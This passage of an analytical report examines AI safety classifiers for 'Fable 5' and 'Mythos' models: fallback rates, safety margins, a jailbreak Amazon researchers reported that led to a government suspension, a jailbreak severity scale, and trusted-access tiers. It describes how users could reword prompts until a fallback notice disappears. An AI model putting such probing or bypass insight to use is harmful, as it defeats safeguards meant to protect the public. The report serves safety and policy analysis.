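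The second pattern is closer to what happened in biology. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A biologist could therefore have met a fallback in nearly every working session while the average stayed below 5%. The security firm CovertSwarm made the same point about its own field, saying "that 5% is the job" for anyone doing security work.

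The share of sessions also gives a session with one diverted question the same weight as a session with fifty. It includes sessions in which the classifiers were right to flag a request, so it isn't a false positive rate.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting. Anthropic had conceded on launch day that the model might block some harmless requests at first, and said it preferred to release it and improve the guardrails afterwards (Fortune, 2026).

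Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. That is probably true for someone with a single question about a blood test. It is less helpful to a scientist who needs repeatable results, because Fable 5 might handle one run of an analysis and Opus 4.8 the next. IntuitionLabs (2026), a technology vendor, advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback, and to repeat important analyses.

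Scores from later versions give an estimate of how much the guardrails reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, are the same model, so a gap between their scores on the same test should come mostly from the guardrails. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On a test of scientific computing in November, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The guardrails can therefore also reduce performance for programmers who never work on security, though how much depends heavily on the task.

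### The safety margin and four classes of cyber use

A classifier's safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request had to look very clearly safe to pass.

In July the company published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block. It divides requests into four classes.

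| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
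| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, incident response, taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic accepts that defenders regularly use some techniques in the prohibited class, such as methods for avoiding detection, but blocks them because they help attackers far more than defenders.

Finding flaws appears in two classes, and the boundary between them depends on what other companies' models can do. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic wants to block the search because it would give attackers a new capability. Once rival models can find it too, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. The classifiers therefore need regular revision even if Fable 5 never changes.

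The list classes incident response and malware analysis as benign, which should reassure the student defenders whose requests older models often refused. In practice, though, the safety margin seems to have extended to much of this work. When Anthropic expanded its access programme in October, it offered verified users fewer blocks on both activities. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also describes the guardrails on Anthropic's public models as ones that "block most cyber work".

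Anthropic defends the margin mainly by arguing that it makes jailbreaks less harmful. Many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour. If the classifier starts blocking well short of dangerous material, someone who gets slightly past its boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. A narrow but harmful jailbreak gets further and unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks the whole class of such behaviours. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the margin also blocks honest users' requests every day, whether or not anyone is attacking.

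### Visible and hidden guardrails

Users see a notice when Fable 5 uses a fallback. An honest user can then take the fallback into account when judging the answer, rephrase the question, complain or apply for trusted access. The notice also helps attackers, who can change the wording until it stops appearing and so learn what triggers a fallback. For developers using the programming interface, the refusal also identifies the classifier responsible.

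A company could make a guardrail harder to probe by hiding it, for example by weakening answers without telling the user. Attackers would then have to judge whether a poor answer came from the guardrail or from a gap in the model's knowledge, but so would everyone else. A programmer might act on the weakened advice, and researchers comparing models would publish scores without knowing that a guardrail had affected them.

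A developer that keeps its guardrails visible can make up for the information this reveals by widening the safety margin, so that a person who finds the boundary is still some distance from anything dangerous. The wider margin causes more false positives. For most subjects, visibility is probably still worth it, because users can't report a mistake they don't know about, and the developer needs those reports to make the classifier more accurate.

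### The Amazon report and the worldwide suspension

Two days after Fable 5's public release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US government officials. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt the model past its guardrails so that it identified several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted them that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both Fable and Mythos within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was not told what the threat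 was. At about 5.30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing the models under export controls. Users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The controls barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees, from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release.

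The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was simple and exposed no capability that other models lacked. It later tested this claim and reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

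Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic showed it to her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the kind of question that defenders normally ask, and that AI models need to answer such questions for defenders to keep up with attackers.

An administration official said other models weren't a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of overconfidence and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the report as isolated.

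Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the particular flaws in the report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what the technique might have produced against harder targets, where Mythos-class models differ from Haiku. A government worried about that possibility would not be reassured that a small model could handle the easy cases. But Anthropic says officials shared no evidence with it that day that the technique worked on harder targets, and neither Moussouris nor Anthropic found any in the report.

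One person told Axios that the episode amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The suspension cut off users for nearly three weeks, whatever they used the model for, which made it far broader than any classifier.

### The return on 1 July

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

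By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had examined both the old and new guardrails and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary of their opinion is accurate, the original shutdown is harder to explain.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. A different technique, or a well-disguised version of the same one, might succeed much more often. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase.

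The company had described the behaviour that Amazon's researchers unlocked as routine defensive work inside the safety margin. By that reasoning, the new classifier removed little danger and made ordinary programming somewhat worse. But it clearly did bring the model back, which most users would have thought a worthwhile trade.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because Anthropic and the government had no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

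The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

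A technique can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a jailbreak might produce work that impresses a professional hacker but require weeks of skilled prompting each time. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise it, for instance when no quick fix exists or when the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

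Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. Getting a model to do the same thing today provides no capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account, the technique in the Amazon report added little or no capability. The finding that took Fable 5 offline worldwide might therefore have scored no higher than CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. An official who thought the technique could reach harder flaws would have scored it higher. Under the scale, settling that disagreement would require testing the technique on harder flaws.

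Whoever picks the "existing tools" for comparison largely determines the measured capability gain, and a developer assessing its own product has an interest in finding that weaker models can do the same. The baseline also moves, so a jailbreak's severity rating falls whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, even if the total danger to the people being attacked has grown. Both problems would be smaller if someone outside the company did the scoring.

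Anthropic set up a programme for researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and promised to start work on the most severe ones as soon as it had confirmed them. In September it said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less severe ones.

### The August biology update

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had deliberately made the old one broad because it believed Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it wanted to release the model before finishing a narrower filter. For the new classifier, staff consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

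In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should have seen fewer of them. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, now to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An 85% fall in flagged requests could come from a better classifier, a smaller safety margin or both. In a hypothetical example, the old classifier flags 1,000 biology requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and the new one flags 150. If those 150 include all 10 dangerous requests, the new classifier lets through 850 more harmless requests and no more dangerous ones. If they include only 6, it also lets 4 dangerous requests through to the stronger model, but Anthropic would report the same 85% fall.

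Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it verified the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A figure would be especially useful because the old classifier blocked nearly every biology question and so missed almost nothing, and a narrower one is likely to miss more. OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra include both how often the model responds safely to severe requests and how often it answers harmless ones, although they cover the model's training and not its classifiers.

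Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways: in August as the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, and in September as the reduction in flags on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be right if everyday questions caused most of the fallbacks, but a virologist asking advanced questions might then see a smaller reduction.

### Looser classifiers in the autumn

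Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, changed the cybersecurity guardrails in roughly the same way the August update had changed the biology guardrails. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Some of that reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 was allowed to search for software flaws, but it still passed the request to an Opus model when a user asked it to write an exploit, carry out a penetration test or look for flaws in a compiled program (one available only as machine code). Requests that the company now permits no longer count as false positives or correct blocks, so the 60% reduction reflects both a better classifier and a more permissive policy.

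Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were about cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

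Because the reductions compound, two successive cuts of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks, and cuts of 85% and then 40% would leave 9% of the original biology blocks. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and in different units, but an ordinary user of Fable 5.2 probably sees only a small fraction of the fallbacks that users complained about in June.

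Anthropic says that the guardrails on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. As with biology, the reported reductions show only the benefit to users. To check the robustness claim, outsiders would need to know how often the guardrails miss harmful requests.

People whose requests trigger a fallback have seen less improvement. In November, flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8, as in June, although Anthropic had since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Each new Fable therefore leaves penetration testers without special access further behind most users.

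### Trusted access at Anthropic

Trusted access can close that gap for people who qualify. On 6 October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals to form a larger Cyber Verification Program. The program has three tiers, which Help Net Security describes in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply |
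|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Security teams, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws |
| Red Team Access | Also penetration testing and simulated attacks on systems the applicant may test | Organisations only |
| Specialized Access | Also testing power grids, flight systems and similar high-risk systems | A small group that Anthropic reviews with the US government |

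Anthropic tested the tiers with Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each challenge. Without verification, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

The model scores 68% under Red Team Access, almost the same as the 67.6% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark with no guardrails. Red Team Access therefore seems to remove nearly all the guardrails that would stop the model on this kind of task, so protection depends on approving the right organisations. Some real-time blocks remain, for example on deploying ransomware. The low score under Defense Access isn't necessarily a fault, because that tier is for defence and the challenges consist of attacks.

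Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which IntuitionLabs described as invitation-only in September. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Since August, companies on Claude's enterprise plans have also been able to use the stronger model, Mythos, without joining a programme. They run it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. The product limits what the model is used for, so Anthropic has less need to investigate each user. But an analyst can't use it to ask about an attack in progress.

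### Trusted access at OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra's cyber limits

OpenAI varies its guardrails by account instead of selling the unrestricted version under another name, but the effect is much the same. In the results given earlier, GPT-6 Astra completes few offensive security tasks under its default guardrails and most of them for users OpenAI has approved.

The two companies used different tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The main difference for an unapproved user is that when a request goes too far, Anthropic passes it to an older model, which may answer in full, while OpenAI trains Astra itself to give as much help as its rules allow.

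OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard guardrails can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI also considers the institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access.

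### Who is left out

These requirements suit a university laboratory or a bank's security department better than an individual. Anthropic excludes freelance penetration testers from Red Team Access regardless of experience. A newcomer to security research may not qualify even for Defense Access, because individuals need a record of reporting flaws. The model might have helped them build that record. An independent biologist would struggle to meet OpenAI's rules because they have no institution whose mission could match the research.

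The wait for approval also excludes organisations that need help immediately, such as a company that has just discovered an intruder. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, but reviews for Red Team Access may take weeks. Organisations waiting for Red Team Access get Defense Access in the meantime if they qualify, which at least covers investigating a break-in.

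Access also depended on nationality when Mythos 5.1 came out. Only a set of US organisations could use it, although Anthropic said it was working with the US government to admit others, including foreign partners. Security staff at a hospital outside the United States may have weaker tools than their American counterparts against the same attackers. The US government helps choose the members of the top tier, which gives Anthropic information about applicants that it couldn't easily get alone, but also makes access partly a matter of foreign policy.

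Forrester, an advisory firm, argued in June in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that Mythos required both approval and "a hefty wallet", and that the divide between rich and poor defenders had widened. Anthropic has since cut the price by a fifth. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for people securing open-source software, which many companies rely on but few pay for.

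Glasswing partners used the restricted Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Organisations outside the programme were presumably running software with similar flaws and had to look for them with weaker models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Choosing among defenders is hard to avoid if the tools are as dangerous as the companies believe, but applicants have good reason to want clear criteria and a way to appeal.

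### Where blocked users went

The fallbacks Anthropic built into Fable 5 are the clearest case of users moving between models. Each fallback sends a user to an older model, and most affected users stay with Anthropic. During the June suspension, everyone who had been using Fable 5 had to go back to an older Claude model, switch to a competitor or wait.

There is little evidence that people left for good. Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model in July, described in the previous section, shows that a refusal can lead a company to use another model, but it is only one case. Complaints on launch day show that people were annoyed, but not that they cancelled their subscriptions.

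Switching to another current Claude model wouldn't necessarily help a security worker, since Anthropic also applies conservative cybersecurity guardrails to Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The tests Anthropic ran in its own defence suggest that Kimi K2.7 is a more promising alternative. If it can find the same flaws as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, a defender loses little by using it for routine work. But a defender who can't get approval to use Mythos 5.2 has no obvious substitute for it on difficult flaws. In November, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without its cybersecurity guardrails.
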